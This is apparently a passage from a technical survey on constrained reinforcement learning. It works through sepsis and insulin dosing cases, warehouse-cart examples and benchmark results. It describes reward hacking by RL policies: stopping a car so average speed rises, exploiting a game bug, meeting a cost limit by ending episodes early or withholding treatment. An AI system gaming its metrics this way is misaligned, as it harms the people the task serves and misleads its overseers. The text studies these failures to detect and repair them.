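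Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to several offline algorithms improved safety by over 400% on simulated tasks whose data contained no violations. This relative figure doesn't show how many violations remained, and the aim was to have none. In medicine, GPT-4's sepsis cost was the best choice for BCQ-Lag, but VOCE and CDT scored lower with it than with no cost.

The language model's cost function is still ordinary code, so a safety officer can review it like a hand-written one.

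### Whether the constraint is the right one, and whether it transfers

Liu and colleagues point out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. The drivers who avoid the first path may be following a safety rule, or they may dislike the rough floor. Both explanations fit equally well until the task changes. If an urgent order makes the first path worth 5 points more, only the drivers who dislike the floor will take it. ICRL assumes a known reward largely to avoid this ambiguity.

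This suggests that demonstrations would be better if they included drivers' choices both when the first path is worth a little and when it is worth a lot. If the drivers refuse it even for urgent orders, it becomes much more likely that they are following a safety rule.

Even when the reward is known, demonstrations generally reveal a constraint only where obeying it made the experts give up reward. The drivers had no reason to take the third path, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether it is dangerous. If a new task puts a valuable pallet there, the learned constraint has to cover a case for which it has almost no data.

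A learned cost transfers poorly to new dynamics when it reflects facts about the old machine. For example, drivers may slow to 2 m/s before a corner because their cart's brakes allow no more. A cost that forbids higher speeds would be too strict for a cart with better brakes and too lenient on a wet floor. According to the survey, learned constraints can generalise well across environments, but its own example shows that this requires the right data and inputs. The right distance between cars merging on a motorway depends on speed, traffic and weather, so a cost learned only from dry days, or without weather as an input, would be wrong in the rain.

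To test transfer between robots, Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple robot called Point and used it, without new labels, to train a four-legged robot called Doggo. They left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost, so it depended only on the surroundings.

| Task | Measure | Doggo with the true cost | Doggo with Point's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
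| Circle | Steps with a violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (limit 40) | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal (limit 40) | Cost | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The transferred cost kept Doggo at least as safe as the true cost did, though Doggo earned somewhat less reward. This is encouraging for rules about obstacles and boundaries, but the test was small, with three runs per task, and it used the same simulator and obstacle sensors. Leaving out speed made the transfer possible, but it also means the cost cannot express a speed limit.

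### Which source to use

| Source | Suits | Avoid it when |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Skilled people follow a rule they can't state, and the reward is reliable | The experts make common mistakes, or the reward leaves out things they care about |
| Labels | People recognise violations, and the policy can make them harmlessly in a simulator | Violations are brief and nobody can label short segments |
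| Comparisons | People can rank episodes more easily than they can find the dangerous step | Evaluators disagree, or can't give new answers during training |
| A language model | People can describe the rule, but the data contain few violations | Nobody is qualified to review the code |

For the warehouse cart, the team can reasonably start with a written rule and have the safety officer review it. They can then show the officer simulated shifts and collect labels for short segments, especially those where the officer's judgment differs from the written cost. Demonstrations by good drivers can help the team find rules that nobody thought to mention, such as slowing down beside a blind corner.

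Labels and comparisons are harder to use for patients, because a policy can't be allowed to make mistakes on them just so that the mistakes can be labelled. Doctors can label past treatment, but the records contain few of the unusual doses that a new policy might recommend, so the guarantee behind RLSF doesn't apply. Demonstrations are plentiful but may not all show expert care, so it is safer to write costs for the hazards that clinicians already know and use ICRL to suggest others. If the learned cost is high for some combination of dose and history, clinicians can review those cases and decide whether doctors were avoiding a danger, following a habit or treating a different kind of patient.

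## How a policy can satisfy its constraint and still do harm

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still have severe episodes. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. A policy can also fail on patients unlike those in its training data. Even without these problems, a policy can meet its limit by doing harm that the cost doesn't count. In sepsis treatment, for example, a limit on overdoses led to a policy that hardly gave the drug at all.

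### A dose limit that led to no treatment

Fang and colleagues first looked at a sepsis policy trained without a constraint, using DDPG, a standard algorithm. It recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min, a level associated with higher mortality, in 7.44% of cases, while doctors gave such doses in 2.27%. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2, and doses above 0.5 count as high. Nearly all of the policy's doses above 0.75 were also above 0.9 (7.40% of cases), compared with three quarters of the doctors'.

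They then trained a policy with the hand-written cost described earlier, which they had modelled on one from the robotics benchmark Bullet-Safety-Gym:

$$c(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[a_{\text{fluid}} > 2000] + \mathbf{1}[a_{\text{vaso}} > 1]$$

Fluid is in millilitres per four hours and the vasopressor dose in µg/kg/min. The training algorithm was CDT, the constrained decision transformer.

The new policy never gave a dose above 0.75 or changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps, so it was perfect by these measures of unsafe dosing. But its highest dose was 0.0011, about a ninetieth of the low end of the typical range. Fang and colleagues consider that dose too small to help a patient.

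The comparison mixes two algorithms, since the 7.44% comes from DDPG and the 0.0011 from CDT. However, Fang and colleagues report that CDT without a cost didn't eliminate the unsafe doses, so switching algorithms doesn't fully explain the change.

### Why the doses fell to almost nothing

Suppose a patient with low blood pressure is about to start a vasopressor. The table shows the hand-written cost of several doses and their immediate effect on the reward, which depends on the SOFA organ-failure score. The reward effects hold if the score includes its usual points for vasopressors and nothing else in it changes during the first step.

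| Dose (µg/kg/min) | Hand-written cost | Immediate change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 1.1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.6 |

The cost applies only to doses above the maximum, so withholding the drug from a patient in shock incurs no cost. A slight excess also incurs the same cost as a threefold one. Fang and colleagues make this criticism about fluids, where 2,001 mL and 3,000 mL both incur a cost of 1. The maximum is the same for every patient, but someone who can't tolerate the drug may need a maximum of zero, while someone else may need a high dose to survive.

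These flaws explain why the constraint permits a dose of zero, but they don't explain why training led to it. A dose of 0.2 also has zero cost. Even a policy that gave every patient a dose of 0.99 would satisfy the constraint, although Fang and colleagues count anything above 0.75 as unsafe.

The reward probably contributed, since it falls when treatment starts and, as printed, has no term for survival. In a typical robot benchmark, a robot that stops moving loses its reward, which discourages overcautious policies. Here the reward did much less to discourage a policy from giving too little treatment.

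But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained with the same reward and no cost still gave high doses. CDT takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs and predicts what a doctor would have done in a record with those totals. Records with no cost include many patients who needed little or no vasopressor, so a low target cost may have steered the policy towards giving little or none. Fang and colleagues don't test this. Retraining with the same cost and a reward for survival would show how much the reward mattered.

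The problem is easy to see in the logs if someone looks at the doses as well as the violations. Doctors gave more than 0.9 µg/kg/min in 1.71% of cases, so if the policy never does, that is a reason to check whether the sickest patients are getting enough. Fang and colleagues found the problem by plotting the policy's doses next to the doctors'. Plotting only patients with low blood pressure would make it clearer.

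One repair is a second cost for the harm of omission. Fang and colleagues note that doctors typically aim for a mean arterial pressure of about 65 mmHg and give vasopressors until the patient reaches it. A simple cost based on this practice is

$$c^{\text{low}}_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{MAP}_t < 65 \;\text{ and }\; a_t < a_{\min}]$$

where MAP is the mean arterial pressure and clinicians choose the minimum dose a_min. A patient who spends six steps at 55 mmHg on a dose of 0.0011 would then add 6 to this cost. It needs its own limit, because in a combined total a policy could offset untreated patients by giving fewer overdoses. A policy might still give everyone exactly the minimum dose, whether or not it raised their blood pressure. Counting every step below 65 mmHg would prevent that, but it would also penalise the policy for patients who don't respond to any dose. Clinicians would need to review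 those cases separately.

### Whether the learned cost fixed the problem

With their learned cost, Fang and colleagues again got a policy that never exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min. Its highest dose was 0.11 and its largest change between steps was 0.10. They describe these doses as more appropriate and not overly conservative.

The highest dose the policy recommended for any patient, including the sickest, was 0.11. That is a hundred times the previous maximum and just inside the typical range, but when doctors gave more than 0.75, the policy recommended less than a sixth as much. It would also never reach 0.20, the norepinephrine dose at which the OVISS model typically advised adding vasopressin. This looks like undertreatment for patients in severe shock.

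The doctors may have given too much, and some patients on very high doses would have died on any dose. We can't tell from the records whether lower doses would have been better, because few patients that ill received as little as 0.11. Still, avoiding overdoses isn't enough to justify a policy that never goes above the bottom of the normal range.

A separate comparison with doctors' doses also gives reason to doubt the figure of 0.11. Fang and colleagues report a typical error (root-mean-square error) of 0.32 for a policy that never gives vasopressors and 1.13 for the policy trained with the learned cost. If every dose of the second policy were between 0 and 0.11, its error could be at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43, so the two results can't both describe the same policy on the same patients in the same units. Fang and colleagues attribute the large error to the policy being conservative, but giving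 no drug at all is more conservative still and has a much smaller error. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it's unclear what doses the policy would give.

### Whether a crude cost is better than none

A designer might defend the hand-written cost by arguing that some protection is better than none. The unconstrained DDPG policy would have given dangerous doses to many patients, and the constraint eliminated those doses. A crude cost is also quick to write and easy to correct after someone notices a problem.

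The defence works well for a warehouse cart, because a cart that becomes too cautious mostly stands still. It is weaker for a patient in shock. Suppose that, out of 100 treatment decisions, 20 call for a vasopressor. An unconstrained policy overdoses the patient in 7 of the 100, and a constrained one withholds the drug in all 20. If the policies are otherwise equally good, the constraint helps only if an overdose does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as withholding a needed dose.

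The sepsis experiments don't support a general rule either. Compared with no cost, the hand-written cost raised the vasopressor score from 46.4 to 52.0 with VOCE and from 51.1 to 56.2 with BCQ-Lag. It lowered the score from 60.1 to 55.2 with COptiDICE and from 62.5 to 59.9 with CDT. The fluid scores also rose with BCQ-Lag and fell with CDT.

These scores may also overrate policies that undertreat, because they depend on which patients' recorded treatment was closest to what the policy recommended. If a policy recommends vasopressors for almost nobody, its closest matches are patients whose doctors gave none, and those patients were probably less ill to begin with. This may be why the CDT policy scored 59.9, when chance would give 50, even though its highest dose was too small to have any effect.

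A crude cost can therefore be better than none when doing nothing is safe, or when the reward or a second constraint protects the benefit. Neither condition held in the sepsis case. The hand-written cost was a useful first draft, but letting the resulting policy decide doses because it had zero violations would have been dangerous.

### Proxies that fail once training optimises them

The hand-written cost had an obvious gap, but a proxy can also look sound in existing data and fail only after training produces a policy that scores well on it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine proxy rewards in an Atari game and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and measured the "true" reward separately.

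In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the neural network reached a certain size. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys and used average speed as the proxy. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never reached its destination. Testing only a small network would have given little warning of this behavior.

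Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated, even in policies that did badly on the true reward. This can happen because the correlation compares episodes under a single policy. Suppose one policy's episodes have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. A second policy's episodes have proxy rewards of 6, 7 and 8 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect within each policy, but switching from the first to the second raises the average proxy reward by 5 and lowers the average true reward by 4. Surrogate endpoints in medical trials have the same problem.

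In the glucose task, the proxy was a measure of the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit for low glucose, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. This is a weak example of harm, because most people would be glad of a policy that puts health first. But it shows that designers have to agree on the outcome before they can say a proxy has failed.

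In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles in the same simulator. Their proxy reward prioritized saving money on insulin, and their true reward measured health risk. They trained new policies starting from a "base policy" that imitated a standard insulin controller. The two rewards were correlated under the base policy, perhaps because a sensible controller gives the most insulin when glucose is high, so expensive periods are also risky ones. But the cheapest policy gives too little insulin.

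| How they trained the insulin policy | True reward, in thousands (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| On the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| On the proxy, with a penalty for choosing different doses from the base policy | −74.8 |
| On the proxy, with a penalty for reaching different glucose levels and doses | −47.6 |
| On the true reward | −43.4 |

The policy trained on the proxy alone did about eight times worse than the base policy. Keeping its doses close to the base policy's prevented this but did not improve on the base policy. If a policy gives slightly less insulin every five minutes, each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose climbs far out of range. The more successful penalty detects this climb because it compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action.

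Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the true reward can suffer. Their theorem is about rewards, but treating a cost as a negative reward gives a version for constraints:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{measured}}}{\sigma_{\text{measured}}} + \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here ΔJ is the rise in average cost per step from the base policy to the new one. Under the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of the cost and r is the correlation between measured and true cost. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies spend their time.

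Suppose that r is 0.8 and that the warehouse cart's base policy spends 90% of its time in the main aisles and 10% in a back corridor. The new policy behaves the same way in each place but divides its time differently. If it spends 15% of its time in the corridor, χ² is 0.85²/0.9 + 0.15²/0.1 − 1, or about 0.03, and the true cost can rise by at most 0.125 standard deviations while the measured cost stays the same. If it spends 50% of its time there, χ² is about 1.8 and the limit rises to one standard deviation. The bound does not cover places where the base policy never goes.

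Laidlaw and colleagues repeat the criticism that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing a cost. They are right that the cost can be a poor proxy, but a constraint also gives the policy an incentive to find dangerous shortcuts that the cost fails to penalize, if those shortcuts earn more reward.

The main sign in the logs is a proxy that keeps improving while an independent measure of the outcome stops improving or gets worse. For an insulin policy, the team could track severe lows or hospital visits. The team should also compare both glucose levels and doses with those of the base policy. Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each detector did poorly on at least one task. One detector separated good and bad policies well in a traffic bottleneck task but did slightly worse than guessing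 in the pandemic task. This fits the glucose result, in which very similar actions led to very different states.

Staying close to a trusted policy is the repair with the best evidence here, but the table makes it look easier than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and report the one that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. Their method also needs a simulator to show which states a policy reaches. Later work tests other repairs in the same glucose simulator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst case among the true rewards that the proxy might represent. In both, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the proxy measures money and the true reward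 measures health. A designer would probably notice such a large mismatch before training, so these tests don't show how well the repairs handle a subtler one.

### Costs that stop when the episode ends

An episode's total cost stops growing when the episode ends, so if harm can end the episode, a policy may stay within its cost limit by doing that harm early.

Suppose a sepsis constraint adds 1 to the cost for every four-hour step with low blood pressure and allows a total of 10 over three days. A patient who survives with low blood pressure throughout has a cost of 18, which violates the constraint, while a patient who has low blood pressure for one day and then dies has a cost of 6, which satisfies it. The sepsis reward without a term for death had the same flaw.

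The Lagrangian method can create a similar incentive. Each step adds r − λc to the score, where r is the reward and c is the cost, so every further step lowers the score if λ is greater than r/c. Suppose the cart delivers one pallet and makes one close pass per hour, λ is 2 and five hours of the shift remain. Carrying on would add 5 − 2 × 5 = −5. If a collision trips the bumper switch, ends the shift and counts as a single close pass, it adds only −2. Parking in a quiet corner would add 0, so a cart that can park scores better by parking than by crashing. The danger is greater for a walking robot that can't easily stop, or for a patient who remains ill whatever the policy does.

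This calculation shows only what the incentives favor, and a trained policy may never find the loophole. But policies do find flaws in how a simulator runs an episode. Pan and colleagues trained policies to fly a plane in an Atari game, rewarding them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, so they earned the survival reward without flying anywhere.

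To catch early endings, the team should log each episode's length and why it ended. Suppose training cuts a robot's average cost per episode from 40 to 20, below its limit of 25, while the average episode falls from 1,000 steps to 400. The cost per step has risen from 0.04 to 0.05, so the robot is behaving more dangerously for a shorter time. A cluster of falls or collisions just before an episode's total cost reaches the limit would be another warning.

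One repair is to add the highest possible per-step cost for every step that an unsafe ending cuts off. The patient who died after six steps would then have 12 added, for a total of 18. That only equals the total for the patient who survived with low blood pressure throughout, so death also needs an extra cost or its own constraint. Safe endings, such as a discharge home or a finished task, should add no cost. For the cart, the five hours cut off by the collision would count as five close passes and bring the collision's score to −12, well below the −5 for carrying on.

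Harm can also appear after data recording stops. Fang and colleagues use data from the first 72 hours after admission, so an injury that becomes apparent on the fifth day isn't counted. Following every patient for a fixed period, such as 90 days, would include these later injuries, even though the policy controls only the first few days.

### Hazards that nobody measured

Sometimes the data doesn't record the harm. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that measures congestion only on its motorways because monitoring every road is too expensive. A policy can then improve the measured traffic by pushing cars onto local streets. They tested a version of this by rewarding speed only near a motorway junction. This proxy was one of four that led to an abrupt fall in the true reward.

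The reward in Pan and colleagues' pandemic task left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, the two things the reward measured. But the restrictions were strict when the public could see few signs of infection, which they warn could cause unrest. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a policy trained on a similar proxy kept restrictions high even when infection rates were low.

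A hazard that neither the cost nor the reward measures won't appear in their logs, but it might appear in other records. If the cart has range sensors only in the main aisles, a shift in traffic towards the loading yard is a warning sign, even though the number of close passes has fallen. The team can compare everything it records under the old and new policies and investigate the largest changes, especially in quantities that affect neither the reward nor the cost. Complaints and accident reports also help because people can report problems that nobody anticipated.

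People can also watch a random sample of episodes. If 2% of shifts contain an unmeasured hazard that an observer would recognise, a random sample of 100 shifts has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the chance is less than 10%. Random checks are good at finding common problems, but finding rare ones takes a deliberate search or a longer period of supervised use.

Once the team knows about the hazard, it can measure the hazard and add a constraint. Until then, the penalty for departing from a trusted policy offers some protection, because people have had time to notice what goes wrong under that policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic task, the best such penalty gave a true reward of −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the base policy, −29.6 for training on the proxy alone, and −2.7 for training on the true reward. The penalty prevented the harm but gained only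 about a fifth of the possible improvement over the base policy. In the glucose task, it gained more than four-fifths.

A simpler option for the cart is a fixed rule that keeps it out of the loading yard until someone installs sensors there. The cart makes fewer deliveries under this rule, but it only drives where close passes count toward the constraint.

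## Testing the metrics before relying on a policy

A team can find many of these failures before a policy controls anything. Each test below takes more resources than the one before it, so it makes sense to run them in order and repair the metrics whenever one fails.

### Scoring known policies before training

The easiest test needs no learned policy. The team calculates the reward and cost of a few policies that people already understand, such as current practice, doing nothing, always taking the strongest action and acting at random. People who know the work rank the same policies without seeing the scores. If their ranking differs from the one based on the metrics, the team should find out why before training a policy.

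The hand-written sepsis cost, which adds 1 for each vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min, fails this test:

| Known policy | Average vasopressor cost per step |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor for anyone | 0 |
| Doctors' recorded doses | At most 0.017 |
| Random doses between 0 and 2 µg/kg/min | 0.5 |
| 2 µg/kg/min for everyone | 1 |

The cost ranks giving no treatment as the safest policy, safer than the doctors' own treatment. Clinicians would have immediately objected that this is unsafe for patients in shock, giving the team a warning of the near-zero doses that followed. Computing this ranking doesn't require predicting how the patients would have responded, because the cost depends only on the dose.

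Ranking policies by cost isn't enough, because the reward can still favour one with a higher cost. The team should also work out which known policy training would prefer, which is the one with the highest return among those that meet the cost limit. Suppose human drivers deliver nine pallets per shift with four close passes, while a parked cart delivers none and has no close passes. Under a limit of three close passes, training would prefer the parked cart. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a learned policy may do better than both, but the safety officer should know that the limit rules out today's practice.

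### Judging the trained policy by other measures

After training, the return and the cost mostly show how well the algorithm worked. To judge the policy, the team needs outcomes, or at least measures that training didn't use. Where possible, these should come from a different source than the training metrics. If the cart's range sensor misses crouching people, a second metric computed from the same sensor will miss them too, but a person watching the aisle will see them.

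The team should then divide the results into groups, such as children and adults or day and night shifts, and choose the groups before looking at the results. Small groups give weak evidence of safety. If none of 30 patients has a severe low, the true share of patients who would have one could still be almost 10%, compared with about 1% if none of 300 patients has one.

The team should deliberately search for worst cases. It should test the cart with a wet floor, a blocked sensor and a person stepping out from behind a rack, and an insulin policy with an unannounced meal or an hour of missing readings. It should also check the results for the worst-affected patient and for the particular training run whose policy it plans to install.

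### New patients in a diabetes benchmark

A policy can pass all these tests on familiar patients and do worse on new ones. Kwon and colleagues measured this with eight constrained algorithms. Their simulator has ten virtual patients in each of three age groups and covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin or a meal. The simulator blocks some unwise recommendations, such as insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, so even the unmodified policies had some protection.

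Each algorithm trained a separate policy for each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, with three runs per combination. Each policy learned on one patient in one-day episodes, then treated the other nine patients in the age group for seven days without further training.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
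|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

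CPO's loss is about two and a half hours a day. On the training patients, the first seven algorithms all met the benchmark's criteria of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5, but none met either criterion on new patients. PCPO had failed to learn during training, so its slight gain means little.

The exact size of the loss is less certain. Kwon and colleagues also report results for each type of diabetes, and CPO's average over the three types is about 80% on new patients instead of 76.7%. Calculated this way, the seven algorithms' losses range from about 5 to 12 points, and most are smaller than before.

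The comparison also doesn't establish why the results got worse. The policies may have fitted one patient too closely, or the other nine patients may be harder to treat under any policy. Running a standard insulin controller on all ten would help distinguish these explanations. Training on one patient is also an extreme case. Each policy trained on the same patient for 5 million five-minute steps, or more than 47 years of simulated time. A designer with ten virtual patients would normally train on several, and the benchmark doesn't test how much of the decline that would prevent.

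Average time in range also hides low glucose, the kind of error that matters most. All seven averages on new patients meet the clinical target of more than 70%. But Kwon and colleagues report a low-glucose event rate of 12.4% for CPO on new patients with type 1 diabetes, and the clinical limit is 4% of time below 70 mg/dL. The event rate may not be exactly a share of time, but it is so far above 4% that CPO would almost certainly exceed the limit.

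### What the training cost allowed

The benchmark's cost adds up penalties for low glucose, high glucose and rapid changes, then multiplies the total by 0.35. If the policy recommends a meal while glucose is in range, the cost at that step leaves out the meal's effect, so the policy isn't penalized for feeding the patient. The episode stops if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, and the reward then subtracts 2 points for every remaining step so that the policy doesn't gain by ending the episode early.

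The cost limit was 100, which is hard to interpret until someone converts it into glucose readings. For steady glucose and an undiscounted daily total, it allows the following:

| Steady glucose (mg/dL) | Cost per step | Time per day within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.53 | 15.9 hours |
| 50 | 1.19 | 7 hours |
| 45 | 2.02 | 4.1 hours |
| 250 | 0.49 | 17 hours |

A policy could keep a patient at 45 mg/dL for four hours every day and still satisfy the constraint, although the clinical limit on time below 54 mg/dL is about 14 minutes a day. Meeting the constraint in training was therefore not strong evidence of safety. For the same reason, the benchmark's finding of worse glucose control on new patients does not necessarily mean that the policies broke their cost limit.

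Kwon and colleagues checked their training signals against clinical metrics by plotting one point per training run. Runs with more reward had more time in range, and runs with a lower cost had a lower risk index. (The second pattern, as described, is a positive correlation, though they call it negative.) Comparing different policies is a better test than comparing episodes under one policy, because a misleading proxy can look fine within a single policy.

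Still, this is a fairly easy check to pass. The cost and the risk index are both calculated from the same glucose readings and both rise at the extremes, so they are almost certain to agree. PCPO may also account for much of the correlation. Its time in range is 37%, while the other seven algorithms have between 83% and 89%, and an outlier that far away can produce a strong correlation even if the other seven show no pattern. Recalculating the correlation without PCPO would be a quick way to check this.

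### What a predictive shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the finished policies. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield pushes the policy towards 15 grams of carbohydrate and away from insulin. Between 60 and 80, it makes no predictions and mostly leaves the decision to the policy, because small errors there had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. At 80 or above, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. It penalizes any pair whose predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above a limit somewhat under 180.

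The penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. A penalty of 5 multiplies the action's odds by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A policy that would have chosen a dangerous dose 90% of the time still chooses it about 6% of the time with a penalty of 5, and 0.04% of the time with a penalty of 10. Kwon and colleagues chose from penalties of 5, 10 and 15 for each algorithm.

The table shows how much the shield changed time in range and the coefficient of variation (CV) for new patients, in percentage points. CV is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, so a lower CV means steadier glucose.

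| Algorithm | Type 1: time in range | Type 1: CV | Type 2, pump: time in range | Type 2, pump: CV | Type 2, no pump: time in range | Type 2, no pump: CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | −2.6 | +13.5 | −6.7 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | −0.7 | +4.2 | **+0.5** | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | −4.3 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | −1.2 | +8.0 | 0.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | −3.2 | +14.2 | −5.5 | +4.5 | **+4.4** |
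| RCPO | +6.9 | −3.9 | +12.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 | **+5.0** |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 | **+5.5** |
| PCPO | −0.1 | −3.6 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The shield usually helped, but less than the abstract suggests. The abstract's gains of 13 to 14 points for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues give an average gain of 6.08 points, but the figures for all eight algorithms average 4.5. The average is about 6.1 only if it is limited to the six algorithms that improved. CRPO gained 11.8 points without a pump, but the standard deviation is given as 0.00 on every metric, which is very unlikely for three separate runs.

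Variability got clearly worse for three algorithms, all without a pump. Kwon and colleagues think this is a side effect of rescue meals, which raise glucose sharply to end a low. The other figures fit that explanation. With PPO-Lagrangian, low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off. TRPO-Lagrangian is harder to defend, because its time in range barely changed and its CV rose to 36.4%, just above the usual clinical target of 36%.

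A simpler shield used fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps, such as stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. With PPO-Lagrangian and type 1 diabetes, it reduced low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but increased high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell by more than 5 points. Kwon and colleagues regard this as a failure, which it is by time in range and the risk index. But low-glucose events were slightly less frequent than with the predictive shield (3.5% versus 4.0%), so a clinician who cares most about lows might not dismiss the simple rules.

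### How far to trust the shield

The shield comes with a proof that if there is at most a probability α that the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any time in the next two hours, an action that passes the check has at least a 1 − α chance of keeping glucose above 70. At α = 5%, the chance of at least one low could still be as high as 46% a day if errors were independent across the day's twelve two-hour periods. The proof also doesn't cover penalized actions that the policy takes anyway.

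The margin of 10 mg/dL is about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 in the main accuracy test. In a separate test on what Kwon and colleagues call the unseen test set, the average errors were much larger:

| Average prediction error (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2, pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2, no pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

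For children with type 1 diabetes, the average error is three times the safety margin. The average over all nine groups, about 15, would hide this. A team planning to use the shield would need a wider margin for children or a better predictor. Kwon and colleagues also don't make clear whether the predictor's training data included the patients used to test the shield. If it did, the shield had an advantage that it would lack with a real new patient.

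Kwon and colleagues tested what happens when patients ignore some of the advice. When patients followed half of the recommendations instead of all of them, time in range under CPO with the shield fell from 83.4% to 80.8%. That loss is small, but they picked the penalty with the best time in range for each case, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would with a penalty fixed in advance.

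The shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions for every algorithm except PCPO. A team should log this rate during testing, because a policy that needs correcting in almost a third of its decisions isn't safe by itself, and any fault in the predictor will often affect treatment.

### Testing a treatment policy on old records

Sepsis has no simulator that doctors trust as much as the diabetes simulators, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that testing a policy on patients may be infeasible or unethical. Researchers therefore use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from records of doctors' decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to explain why this is difficult.

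Fang and colleagues calculated the Constraint Transformer's survival scores from samples of N patients who survived and N who died. For each patient, they took the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's. The score is the share of survivors among the N patients with the smallest differences. The idea is that a policy is probably good if patients did well when their doctors agreed with it.

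The baseline algorithm, DDPG, scored 51.15%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With N at 500, luck alone would typically move the score from a single draw by about 1.6 points. A score of 60% means that 60 of every 100 closest matches survived. Fang and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that a policy is optimal, but a policy that scores 60% doesn't have a 60% chance of being the best one.

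The calculation also depends on how the differences are ranked. In this invented example, N is 2:

| Patient | Policy's dose | Doctor's dose | Policy minus doctor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | Died |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | Died |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Survived |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Survived |

Sorting the differences by absolute size makes C and D the closest matches and gives a score of 100%. But Fang and colleagues write that they sort the differences in ascending order, and they never mention taking absolute values. Sorting the signed differences would put A and B first and give a score of 0%.

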